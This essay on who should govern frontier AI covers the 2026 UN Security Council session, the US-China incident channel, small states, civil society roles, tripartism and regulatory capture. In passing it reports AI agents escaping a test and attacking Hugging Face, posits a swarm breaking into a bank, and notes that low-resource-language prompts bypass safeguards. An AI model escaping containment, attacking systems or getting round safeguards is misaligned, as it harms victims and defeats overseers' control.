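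Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, largely agreed with the briefers. He said governments "cannot outsource to private companies the first duty of government" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He called for rigorous testing, for governments to be able to see what companies are doing, and for stronger defences in case a tested model still causes harm. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to work towards a single set of global principles and standards. Barrot compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age and said the international community must now regulate AI.

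China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also said every country should be free to choose its AI technology, criticised unnamed powers that seek "digital hegemony", and urged countries to promote open-source models, which Chinese developers often release. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports his remarks alongside the American response. His remarks did not commit China to letting outsiders test its models.

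Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected the requests. He said worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or constrain it with new global governance. The Center on International Cooperation quotes him as saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The session produced no agreement or common limit on the pace of development, as RMF24 reports in *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*, though France had convened it as a briefing, not a negotiation.

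Three heads of American companies asked for some form of common international standards, and the American government declined. Usually, governments are said to want rules and companies to resist them. One could discount the requests because companies risk little by asking for global standards that Washington is certain to refuse, but Anthropic at least has been consistent. Its co-founder Jack Clark told the Council's first AI meeting, in July 2023, that the world could not trust the big developers to guarantee safety (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can’t be trusted*). The chief executives' requests in 2026 were also more modest than Bengio's, since they wanted governments to measure, report and verify, while he wanted developers to need a licence.

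### The American case for national rules

Kratsios defended his refusal by arguing that governments must understand AI before they can govern it. Most have very few people who can test a frontier model, so an international regulator set up today would have to borrow its experts from the companies or from the few governments that have them. On this view, it would be better for each country to train its own experts and set up its own institutions, while international meetings spread whatever works. He also offered allies a share in the technology's benefits.

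Trump cares more about growth and sovereignty. He told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI. He expects AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and said his government would encourage it while watching it closely through the Department of Justice.

A defender of the American position could add that national rule-makers are more accountable than global ones. Americans who think federal policy is too lax can vote for someone else, but they can't vote out the head of a UN agency. Separate rules also let countries learn from each other's mistakes, whereas a bad global rule affects every country at once.

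The US government has also shown that it can act alone, without a treaty. Anthropic obeyed the June order against its newest models within days, and had restored access by early July. Around the same time, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI said the government had insisted that the company first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners.

Kratsios is probably right that expertise has to come first, but that doesn't make common standards a mistake. Britain built its own AI safety institute early and now wants global standards as well. If two countries test models in the same way, each can check and use the other's results, so common testing methods should help a country with few experts catch up. The American government's safeguards also depend heavily on its attitude to AI safety. Trump has called worries about AI safety a "hoax", as Hughes recalls, and the accord he signed with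 six companies a week after his speech is voluntary.

A national government also answers only to its own citizens. The June order shut out users in allied countries, whose governments had no say in it. National rules protect foreigners when the country hosting the developers chooses to protect them, and Australia learned in 2026 that this may not be enough.

Even a sizeable country may find it hard to diverge from Washington. Britain did not join the more than twenty countries that backed a Norwegian and Finnish call for global rules. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, told Hughes that this was partly because Britain has special access to American models through its AI Security Institute and wants to stay aligned with Washington. But Burnham's government told developers that it expects full visibility of new models, and threatened to legislate if they refuse. For the G20 plan to work,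 though, Britain needs the support of both the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026).

### The US-China incident channel

The American position leaves room for deals between governments. Trump received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House on 24 September, the day after the Council session. The next day the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI, as Axios reported. Before the meeting, the two sides had discussed a notification system for incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Arab News. Washington calls the new talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

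An incident channel can prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose a swarm of agents from an American company escapes during a test and breaks into a Chinese bank. Chinese officials could easily take this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A quick message explaining that it was an accident, and what the company is doing to stop it, might prevent that. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them. An incident channel doesn't require either side to trust the other's intentions or admit inspectors, and both benefit from it even if they keep racing.

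The channel is therefore a good example of cooperation without a global body, but it can do only a small part of what the briefers asked for. It doesn't set testing standards or prevent incidents. A government can also share only what it knows. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found out on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, about a week after the attack. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, the US government could have truthfully denied knowing about the attack during that week. A channel between two countries also doesn't help a third, so Albanese's government would have needed its own arrangement with Washington or with OpenAI.

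### Which governments

Countries without frontier developers have the most to lose if the decisions stay in Washington and Beijing. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made their case on 23 November 2026 at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which her government hosted with the UN. She said small states often get no chance to contribute to rules that affect them, according to a UN News report republished by allAfrica (2026). In an interview, she agreed that a developer should have to pay if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and that Barbados should have a "kill switch" to shut off that developer's models in an emergency. She said being able to stop using a product "has to be a condition of the sale".

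A kill switch would help if a model that Barbados had bought misbehaved, say in a hospital or a tax office, but it would not stop an agent in a foreign data centre from attacking a bank in Bridgetown. To deal with such an attack, Barbados would need a foreign court to make the company pay, or an agreement with the government of the country where the company is based. President Macron suggested at the same summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before selling in a market. He said 18 heads of state and government had signed the Call, up from six on the opening list two weeks earlier. The European Union could enforce such a condition because companies want its customers. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a company could leave. Small states therefore have more to gain from acting with others than large states do.

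António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That would be about two-thirds of the 163 delegations. He probably meant the smaller international initiatives on AI. The claim cannot be literally true, because every UN member belongs to the General Assembly, which discussed the Dialogue before creating it by consensus.

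The UN's AI Advisory Body examined seven initiatives outside the UN for its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, among them the Bletchley Declaration and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It found that 118 countries were party to none of them, while the seven members of the G7 were party to all. Chesterman, who was the body's principal researcher, uses the same finding. Some initiatives were by invitation only, but countries could ask to join others, and a small foreign ministry may not have had anyone to send. Lack of interest is a less likely explanation now. According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier.

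Small states also know things that large ones don't. The UN's scientific panel reported in November that AI models perform far worse in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them. A safety test in English may therefore miss a failure that matters a great deal in Barbados.

**The case for a small group.** In a July 2026 *Financial Times* article, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set accepted standards and provide impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and risks. Countries and companies that took part and followed the rules would get access to the technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Only a few countries host frontier developers, so an agreement among them would cover nearly all the models that matter. They could also share secrets, such as newly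 discovered security holes, that they would never disclose to 193 delegations. And in a body that works by consensus, each additional government can block a decision. Guterres himself said at Bridgetown that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon lies with two countries and a few companies, which can be read as support for starting with those two countries.

Finance shows how a small group's rules can spread, and why outsiders may resent them. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. It now has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, and banks are wary of countries on its "grey list". Barbados, which belongs to a regional partner body but not to the task force, was on that list from 2020 to 2024. The system works because the members control most of the world's banking. But its rules also reached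 countries that had little part in writing them, which is close to what Mottley fears for AI.

A small group of governments would have less control over AI than over banking once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone with enough computing power can then run the model in any country. The group could still usefully start with how to test new models, since few other governments have the means to test them. The case for excluding other countries is much weaker for rules on who pays for damage and whom a government must warn, because any country could be harmed.

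### Whom the public trusts

If the case for governments rests on accountability to the public, it matters whether the public wants them to decide. Three large surveys from 2025 give some idea, although they predate the incidents of 2026.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the consulting firm KPMG to survey 48,340 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About 70% thought AI needed regulation. Of the kinds they were asked about, 76% supported international laws, 71% supported joint regulation by government and industry, and 69% supported regulation by national governments. People could choose more than one, so the answers do not show that anyone preferred a global regulator to a national one, but they suggest that Trump's hostility to international rules has little public support worldwide.

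Trust in those who would regulate is lower. The *Ipsos AI Monitor* for 2025 surveyed about 23,000 people in 30 countries. A little over half trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while slightly under half trusted companies that use AI to protect their personal data. The gap is small, and the two questions asked about different kinds of trust. The second also covered any company that uses AI, such as a shop handling customer records, rather than just those that train frontier models. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are, only 31% trusted the government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the survey.

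For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked 28,333 adults in 24 countries, and a separate sample of Americans, whether they trusted particular governments to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own country to do so, but the share ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. The median was 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. In most of these countries, therefore, only a minority would trust a forum led by the United States at the start, and a deal between the United States and China might inspire even less confidence.

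## The case for civil society having a formal role

People who trust neither their government nor the AI companies may want somebody at the talks who works for neither. Trade unions, human rights groups and charities have asked to take part since the Bletchley summit. Hosts usually admit some of them as guests, but a host can leave a group off the list or close the talks to guests on the most important day. If these groups had a formal role, written rules would guarantee their access and set out what they may do there.

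Supporters of a formal role for civil society make three arguments. The first is that people whose lives AI changes have a right to be heard. The second is that these people know of harms that companies and ministries don't see. The third is that regulators find it harder to do a company favours when outsiders can watch them work. Someone could accept one argument and reject the others, and each supports a somewhat different role.

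### The right to be heard

A tribunal lets people speak before it takes away their licence, even if it already has all the facts. Unions and rights groups want people affected by AI to be heard in the same way. Before the Bletchley summit, they sent an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, which the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, published in full. Their examples of those affected included workers fired by an algorithm, loan applicants profiled by postcode, and people living under biometric surveillance.

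An obvious objection is that nobody elected these groups, and a think tank or campaign group may have no members. Unions are a partial exception, because their members choose their leaders directly or through delegates. The TUC's 48 member unions have 5.5 million members. The International Trade Union Confederation, which also signed the letter, represents 191 million in 167 countries and territories, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. Still, people join a union mainly for help with pay and conditions, and very few have voted on what it should tell governments about frontier models.

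Civil society groups don't need to be elected to give evidence at international talks, just as witnesses don't need to be elected to give evidence to a parliamentary committee. Their lack of an electoral mandate is a much stronger objection to giving them a share in the decision, because a minister who makes a bad decision can lose office, while the head of a charity answers only to its trustees. The right to be heard therefore supports guaranteeing these groups a hearing, and perhaps requiring governments to reply, but not giving them a vote.

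### Harms that companies and ministries miss

When a warehouse uses an AI model to decide whom to dismiss, the warehouse's union sees the effects. The developer that tested the model in a laboratory and the officials who read the results see little of them. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, told the Bletchley summit that safety testing must look at AI systems where people actually use them (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*, 2023). Chinasa Okolo, then at the Brookings Institution, also attended, and she told Scientific American that the main conversations left out harm to data labellers, the workers who sort and tag training data (*AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*).

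Some of this knowledge is also relevant to catastrophic risk. At a meeting in Geneva in July 2026, researchers from the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI presented plans for a report on safety in the countries of the Global Majority. They said it was much easier to bypass a model's safeguards with prompts in a language that has little written material online, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). Someone who wants help with a weapon could ask in such a language. The researchers also said that failures are harder to detect in countries whose institutions have little capacity to look for them.

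Governments could get much of this knowledge by commissioning research or inviting written evidence, without giving civil society groups a seat at the talks. But they would have to ask before the agenda is set, because evidence about unfair dismissals is no use to a meeting that won't discuss employment. Most civil society groups also know far less than developers about what the newest models can do. Their knowledge is therefore a better argument for consulting them on the agenda than for giving them equal weight on every technical question.

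### Watching the regulator

The argument about favours comes from tripartism, a theory of business regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed it in *Tripartism* (1991) as a cure for regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. They developed it further in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

Ayres and Braithwaite start from a dilemma. Regulation often works best when inspectors and firms cooperate, with the firm fixing problems in good faith and the inspector overlooking technicalities. This cooperation grows when the same people deal with each other repeatedly, but so does corruption, because each side learns whether the other will keep a secret. An earlier study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies by Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute if they oversaw a few companies in a single industry, sent the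 same inspectors each time, and recruited many of them from that industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that this could be a sign of healthy cooperation or of capture.

An AI safety institute that tests models from a handful of developers and hires some of its staff from them fits this description closely. The traditional remedies are to rotate the inspectors or bind them with detailed rules, which makes capture harder but also hinders cooperation.

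Under tripartism, the regulator and the firm keep their close relationship, but a public interest group joins them. The group has three powers:

- it can see all the information that the regulator has;
- it has a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate;
- it can sue or prosecute the firm under the same law as the regulator.

An invented example shows why access matters. Suppose overlooking a missing safety test is worth 20 to an official, perhaps because the company will later offer a good job, but exposure would mean a loss of 50. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the official's expected gain is 20 − 50*p*, which is positive only while *p* is below 0.4.

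With nobody watching closely, *p* might be 0.1, for an expected gain of 15. If one outside group has full access and a 0.3 chance of noticing the favour, independently of everyone else, the chance that somebody notices rises to 1 − (0.9 × 0.7), or 0.37, and the official can still expect a small gain. A second group with the same access raises the chance to about 0.56. The official can then expect to lose about 8, so the company would have to offer at least 28 instead of 20. Ten groups that see only press releases, each with a 0.01 chance of noticing, would raise the chance from 0.1 to only about 0.19.

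The company could try to win over the groups as well. In the mathematical model in *Responsive Regulation*, the company has to win over all of them, because any group that stays honest can take it to court. Even if it succeeded, the groups' members could leave and found a new one. Ayres and Braithwaite call this *contestable* guardianship, by analogy with a market in which a monopolist keeps prices low for fear that a rival will enter.

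Outside groups could also do harm by treating every sensible concession as a betrayal. Ayres and Braithwaite take this danger seriously, because a campaign group that thrives on conflict may lose donations if it compromises. But they argue that a seat gives such a group something to lose, and that exclusion encourages its zeal, because a group that cannot get real results has to offer its supporters symbolic victories.

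The evidence for giving civil society a formal role is thin. A study by John Scholz of workplace safety in 34 US states found that enforcement prevented fewer injuries where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that he measured involvement by the number of complaints, that poor enforcement may cause complaints, and that filing a complaint is very different from having a seat. These are fair points, but they don't show that a seat would work better, and the 1991 article calls its own case "purely theoretical". A critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate the subtle ways interest groups exert influence.

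Applying tripartism to international talks is harder still. Ayres and Braithwaite designed it for enforcing laws a legislature has already passed, and they thought its simplest form, which includes only one outside group, was too narrow for writing rules. International AI talks mostly produce declarations, which give nobody the right to sue. The theory fits better where a national institute deals privately with a developer over test results. METR's staff at Anthropic already have much of the access that tripartism requires, but Anthropic chose METR, and an observer meant to prevent collusion shouldn't be chosen by the company it watches.

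### Who has been let in

More than 100 organisations criticised the Bletchley summit as "a missed opportunity" in an open letter on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened (Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023)). Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for public control over data, coordinated the letter with the TUC and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main American union federation. They called the summit "a closed door event" and wrote that it had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. They also thought it focused too much on remote catastrophes, a complaint that many AI safety researchers reject.

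Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, said the organisers kept it small because the venue was small and they wanted a tightly focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). Scientific American later put attendance at about 150. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) promised opportunities for wider debate beforehand, but reserved the summit itself for participants "who have already done thinking in this area". That test favours research institutes that study frontier AI over unions whose members have to live with its effects, which may help explain why no trade union was on the attendee list.

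Kak was admitted, and on the second day she told the leaders and executives that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". She said the talks needed many perspectives, but people who represent public interests should drive them. She also warned that the companies' new agreement on testing would stay fragile until lawmakers wrote it into national law. Eleven organisations that had attended but had not been able to change the agenda then published their own letter, objecting that the summit had neglected present harms such as discrimination and job losses.

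India did much more to open its 2026 summit in Delhi. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that it was the first in the series that people could attend without an invitation, and that it recorded 600,000 participants, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris a year earlier. The government set up working groups and put civil society sessions on the official programme. One side event brought together more than 400 people from civil society, universities, companies and governments.

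*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that civil society "was not permitted to attend" on 19 February, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke before heads of state and senior executives. Neither account of the exclusion mentions a reason from the organisers. Security is a plausible reason, with so many leaders present, but the executives were admitted. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, also noted that the summit clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. She made her criticisms on a panel that the organisers had put in a distant room, in the last session of the last day.

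**AI for Good, 2025.** The International Telecommunication Union (ITU)'s yearly AI for Good summit is mostly a conference and exhibition, so it has little direct bearing on safety rules. But it is a UN event, and companies are very visible there. ITU (2025) reported more than 11,000 participants from 169 countries at the summit and a related UN meeting that week. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, counted 82 speakers on the main stage, including 37 from industry, five from universities and three from civil society.

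Abeba Birhane, who leads an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, says the organisers told her about two hours before her keynote to change her slides or give up the talk. She took out references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel, changed "genocide" to "war crimes", and dropped a slide accusing Meta of illegally downloading data. She refused to remove a slide headed "No AI for War Crimes" that showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon and other companies. *AI for good, with caveats* (Goudarzi, 2025) reports that the organisers suggested adding hundreds of other logos to avoid singling those companies out. Shortly before she was due on stage, they let her keep the slide.

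According to an editor's note on a shorter version of Birhane's account in Coda Story, the ITU responded that all speakers were welcome to share their personal views, but it did not deny asking for the cuts. Most of the detail comes from Birhane, who is an academic rather than a delegate from a campaign group. Even so, her experience shows that an invitation gives a speaker little protection. A written rule that speakers choose their own material would have settled the matter before she arrived.

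### Whether larger meetings decide less

Clifford's wish for a focused meeting was reasonable. *Empowering Stakeholders*, a law article on regulation by collaboration, concludes that such schemes need at least a local issue, groups willing to cooperate, and a way for the mainstream to keep out the fringe. AI safety is a global issue, and the groups that care about it often disagree so bitterly that they would probably never all approve the same text.

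Most civil society participants would not need to approve anything. The 600,000 participants at the Delhi summit were not negotiating, so their presence did not stop more than 90 countries, including the United States and China, from signing the declaration. An observer who can read the drafts and speak at fixed points takes up some time but cannot block a decision. The stronger worry is that diplomats will stop speaking frankly when campaigners are listening, and then settle everything in private.

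Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a version of this problem in a note to their 1991 article. They accept that the parties will sometimes need to meet in pairs or small groups, as long as they bring any deal back to a full meeting where everyone can discuss it openly. A summit could do the same by letting governments bargain in private and then giving observers a day to respond to the draft before anyone signs.

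### What the groups ask for

Civil society groups most often ask for a part in setting the agenda. Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" in which organisers invite more and more civil society speakers but still exclude them from choosing the topics. They also want shared sessions, or "mingled tracks", in which officials, companies and campaigners work through the same question together, instead of separate programmes for governments and everyone else. Because each host starts afresh, they propose a permanent coordinating body and a way to track whether governments keep their promises from earlier summits.

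Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities, and a right to attend talks there is of little use to people who can't afford to stay. Many delegates from poorer countries will also need visas. Alanoca and Okolo therefore also ask for financial help and for dates in 2027 that don't shut out whole regions.

Participants at the Geneva meeting in July 2026, held just after the UN's Global Dialogue, complained that the UN had not explained how their contributions shaped its decisions. The meeting drew 180 people, 70 of them from civil society and 17 from industry. An obvious remedy is to publish reasons for accepting or rejecting the main proposals. American regulators already have to answer significant public comments before they issue a rule, and a court can strike the rule down if they don't. The Dialogue's co-chairs could group the 1,500 submissions and reply to the main points, since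 they could hardly answer each one. This would cost far less than flying in more delegates, and it would help groups that can't travel.

A more ambitious proposal, the Citizens' Track, would set up hundreds of local assemblies around the world where ordinary people discuss AI. Their conclusions would feed into the Dialogue and the Geneva summit at fixed "docking points". This could partly answer the complaint about unelected campaigners, if the assemblies don't just attract people who already have strong views.

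None of these requests would give outsiders all the information the regulator has, which is tripartism's first requirement. Governments would have good reasons to hesitate to share it, because a detailed report on how a model helped to design a pathogen is itself dangerous. They could let a few security-cleared observers read such reports and say publicly whether the official summary is accurate. This would probably do more to prevent collusion than another panel discussion.

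### Who pays, and who gets the seat

The groups that would watch the companies sometimes take money from them or their investors. The Bletchley list of academic and civil society bodies included the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016. Mozilla signed the letter against the dominance of big technology companies, but it gets most of its revenue from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Mozilla's browser. Hickok works for the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies.

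Philanthropic money raises a different problem. The same Bletchley list included Open Philanthropy, a foundation that regards catastrophic risk from AI as one of the world's most pressing problems. It had given grants to several other bodies on the list, including the Centre for AI Safety, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the RAND Corporation. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Funding affects which concerns have full-time researchers, and those researchers are the most likely to have "already done thinking in this area" when a host draws up the guest list. The grants don't show that the recipients were wrong or that the foundation told them what to think, since it may well have chosen them because they already shared its concerns.

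Governments should at least require accredited groups to declare their interests, as candidates for the UN's scientific panel already do. The planners of the Citizens' Track suggest raising money from several sources, including local ones. Ayres and Braithwaite would have the state pay for weaker groups to hire technical experts, although a government could then withdraw the money from groups that criticise it. Unions have an advantage here, because most of their income comes from their members.

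Civil society groups also disagree among themselves. Some critics of Bletchley only wanted it to cover more risks. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she was starting to worry that even a focus on risks was "overly helpful to corporations", and she wanted regulation to start from people's rights. The Centre for AI Safety wants governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. If civil society had only one seat, the host would have to choose between these views.

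Disagreement among civil society groups matters more if they negotiate than if they are there to watch, since rival watchers have an incentive to expose each other's mistakes and conflicts of interest. Ayres and Braithwaite generally prefer to admit only one group, to avoid "a babble of many conflicting voices". They mention two democratic ways to choose it. Political parties could say in their manifestos which groups they would admit, or each citizen could get a publicly funded voucher to give to a group, with the seat going to the group that collects the most.

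Neither method works easily across borders, because there is no world electorate to read the manifestos or spend the vouchers. It would be more workable to reserve separate places for unions, human rights groups and AI safety researchers, and let each community choose its own delegates. Unions already have the federations to do this, and worker and employer delegates vote alongside governments in the International Labour Organization. Human rights groups and AI safety researchers would first have to agree on who belongs to their communities.

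## Whether companies in fact shape the outcomes

Civil society groups want to watch the talks partly because they suspect that companies already steer them. They fear regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses that term only when an outcome goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. This excludes bad rules that governments chose for their own reasons and good rules that companies asked for.

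### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a testing rule would cost five AI developers $200 million a year each, and not having the rule would cost each of 200 million adults $10 a year. Without the rule, the public would lose $2 billion a year and the companies would save only $1 billion. But each company could sensibly spend many millions on lobbyists to block the rule. Hardly any adult would spend a week studying a draft regulation to save $10, especially as they would get the $10 anyway if other people did the work.

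George Stigler, another economist, applied similar reasoning to regulators in 1971, writing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry." One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to set higher limits where farmers owned many trucks and lower limits where trucks threatened the railways' short-haul business. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) stresses that capture in Stigler's sense is a predictable result of these incentives and need not involve corruption.

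The theory fits AI imperfectly. Someone who thinks AI could kill her has far more than $10 at stake, and wealthy donors already pay many full-time AI safety researchers and campaigners.

Stigler expected established firms to want strict rules, such as licences, that keep newcomers out. A later version of the idea, called "Baptists and bootleggers", is named after two groups that favoured Sunday bans on selling alcohol in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers quietly welcomed them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The bootleggers would be large developers that can afford licences that start-ups can't.

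An industry can also capture a regulator by getting rules weakened or dropped. Critics can therefore accuse a company of capture both when it opposes a licence, by saying it is gutting the rules, and when it supports one, by saying it is shutting out rivals. An accusation of capture is weak unless the accuser explains which outcome would be bad for the public, and why, before looking at what the companies want.

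Companies can also influence outcomes through the information they give regulators. A regulator that can't measure a danger itself has to use the company's figures, and the company decides which tests to run and which results to mention. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described an almost opposite problem. She used the term "information capture" for cases where companies send the regulator so much technical material that only other well-funded participants can keep up.

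Officials may also adopt the industry's views without noticing. Somebody who spends years among engineers from the same few companies may start to expect a justification for every delay. Some officials hope to work for those companies later, or already have. Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs until 2022 and had a reputation as a critic of the technology industry. He then became an adviser to the French developer Mistral AI and a shareholder in it, and pressed for looser treatment of companies like it in the EU's AI Act.

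Metcalf (2025), in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), his reasons are that the technology changes quickly, the industry knows much more than its regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Rapid change probably matters more than it first seems to, because each time the rules need revision, lobbyists get a new chance to influence them. Metcalf's argument concerns the risk of capture and doesn't show whether it has happened.

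### Access, influence and capture

A company with access to the talks has influence only if a text or decision changes because of what the company wanted. That influence counts as capture only if the change also leaves the public worse off.

The best evidence of influence would be a draft from before the lobbying, a record of what the company asked for, and a later draft that includes it. Even this evidence can mislead, because other people may have asked for the same thing. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter warns that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture. Researchers can rarely make this comparison for summit declarations, because hosts don't usually publish their drafts, so they have mostly asked insiders or counted documents instead.

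### What insiders say and what companies write

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think tank researchers and others who follow AI policy, mainly in the United States. They did not contact anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 of the interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, control of information in 9, and donations and gifts in only 4. Advocacy here covers private meetings and dinners as well as formal lobbying.

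A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight "in the … technical weeds". The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about strategy using statistics that only the military can produce. Another expert thought such technical discussions push civil society aside because they turn a political question in which many groups have a stake into one for technicians.

Most of the experts worried that companies would secure weak rules or none. Stigler's main concern, that companies would use policy against competitors, came up in only three interviews. One expert thought AI developers weren't trying to use policy this way because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully, but that reason is weaker now that they have made more commercial progress.

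Most of the experts interviewed did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many were uneasy about its influence. They also disagreed about what the public interest is, and together suggested 14 goals for regulation. The sample was small and not random, and the interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. The study is a good guide to where influence might be found, but it can't show that influence changed a particular text.

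Public comments are better documented. American agencies must usually invite public comments before making a new rule, and must consider what they receive. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They removed short comments, mass mailings and duplicates, then counted the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

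Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length. If companies were practising information capture in these comments, one would expect theirs to cite the most. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did, and cited laws and court cases especially often. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but other organisations also cited their own. Just 38 organisations accounted for over half of all such self-citations, and 13 of them were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

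Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This seems right, but counting citations can miss the sources of a developer's advantage. A company has nothing to cite when it describes an unpublished test of its own model, and it doesn't need to put its best evidence in a public letter if it can call the official in charge.

The study also did not measure whether any comment changed a rule, and the earlier research it reviews is divided. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses disproportionately influenced final rules. Alexander Love, who studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, found that in about two-thirds of their references to comments, agencies made no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments they rejected, particularly those from wealthy groups, possibly to protect themselves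 in court.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is more closely related to the international talks. It examines 100 news articles, 75 of them Reuters reports from the months around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits, for 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and private meetings to hype, and finds 249 instances. The Reuters articles from around the first two summits contained about two instances each, and those from around Paris about three.

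These numbers are weak evidence of influence. The two people who labelled each article agreed exactly on only 21 of the 100 before they discussed their differences. Some of the most common mechanisms involve breaking or misreading privacy, copyright and labour laws, which may be serious misconduct but doesn't necessarily change any rule. Lobbying appears in only 3% of the Reuters articles, probably because reporters see little of it. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

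### The EU code of practice

The EU has come closest to providing a before-and-after comparison. Its AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, including frontier models, and provides for a code of practice that explains how to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that it creates no new legal obligations. But the code gives companies a convenient way to show that they comply with the Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting from September 2024 and published three drafts before the European Commission released the final text on 10 July 2025.

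Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) is the most detailed account of company influence on the code. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, investigated the drafting with a German counterpart, LobbyControl. The two groups interviewed insiders and obtained confidential lobbying papers.

Nearly 400 organisations took part in the drafting. Just over 30 were model developers, about half of them American. The developers also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. The other participants could not attend these workshops and, according to sources, never received the promised minutes. In the general meetings, they had to submit questions beforehand through an app and could respond to other speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant recalled the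 organisers telling them that only minor changes would be possible.

Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other groups "heavily outweighed" the model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper on the second draft in the German parliament's register, likewise describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society". The other groups did outnumber the developers, but a company facing a few hundred opponents in a muted video call is not at much of a disadvantage if it also has its own meeting with the drafters.

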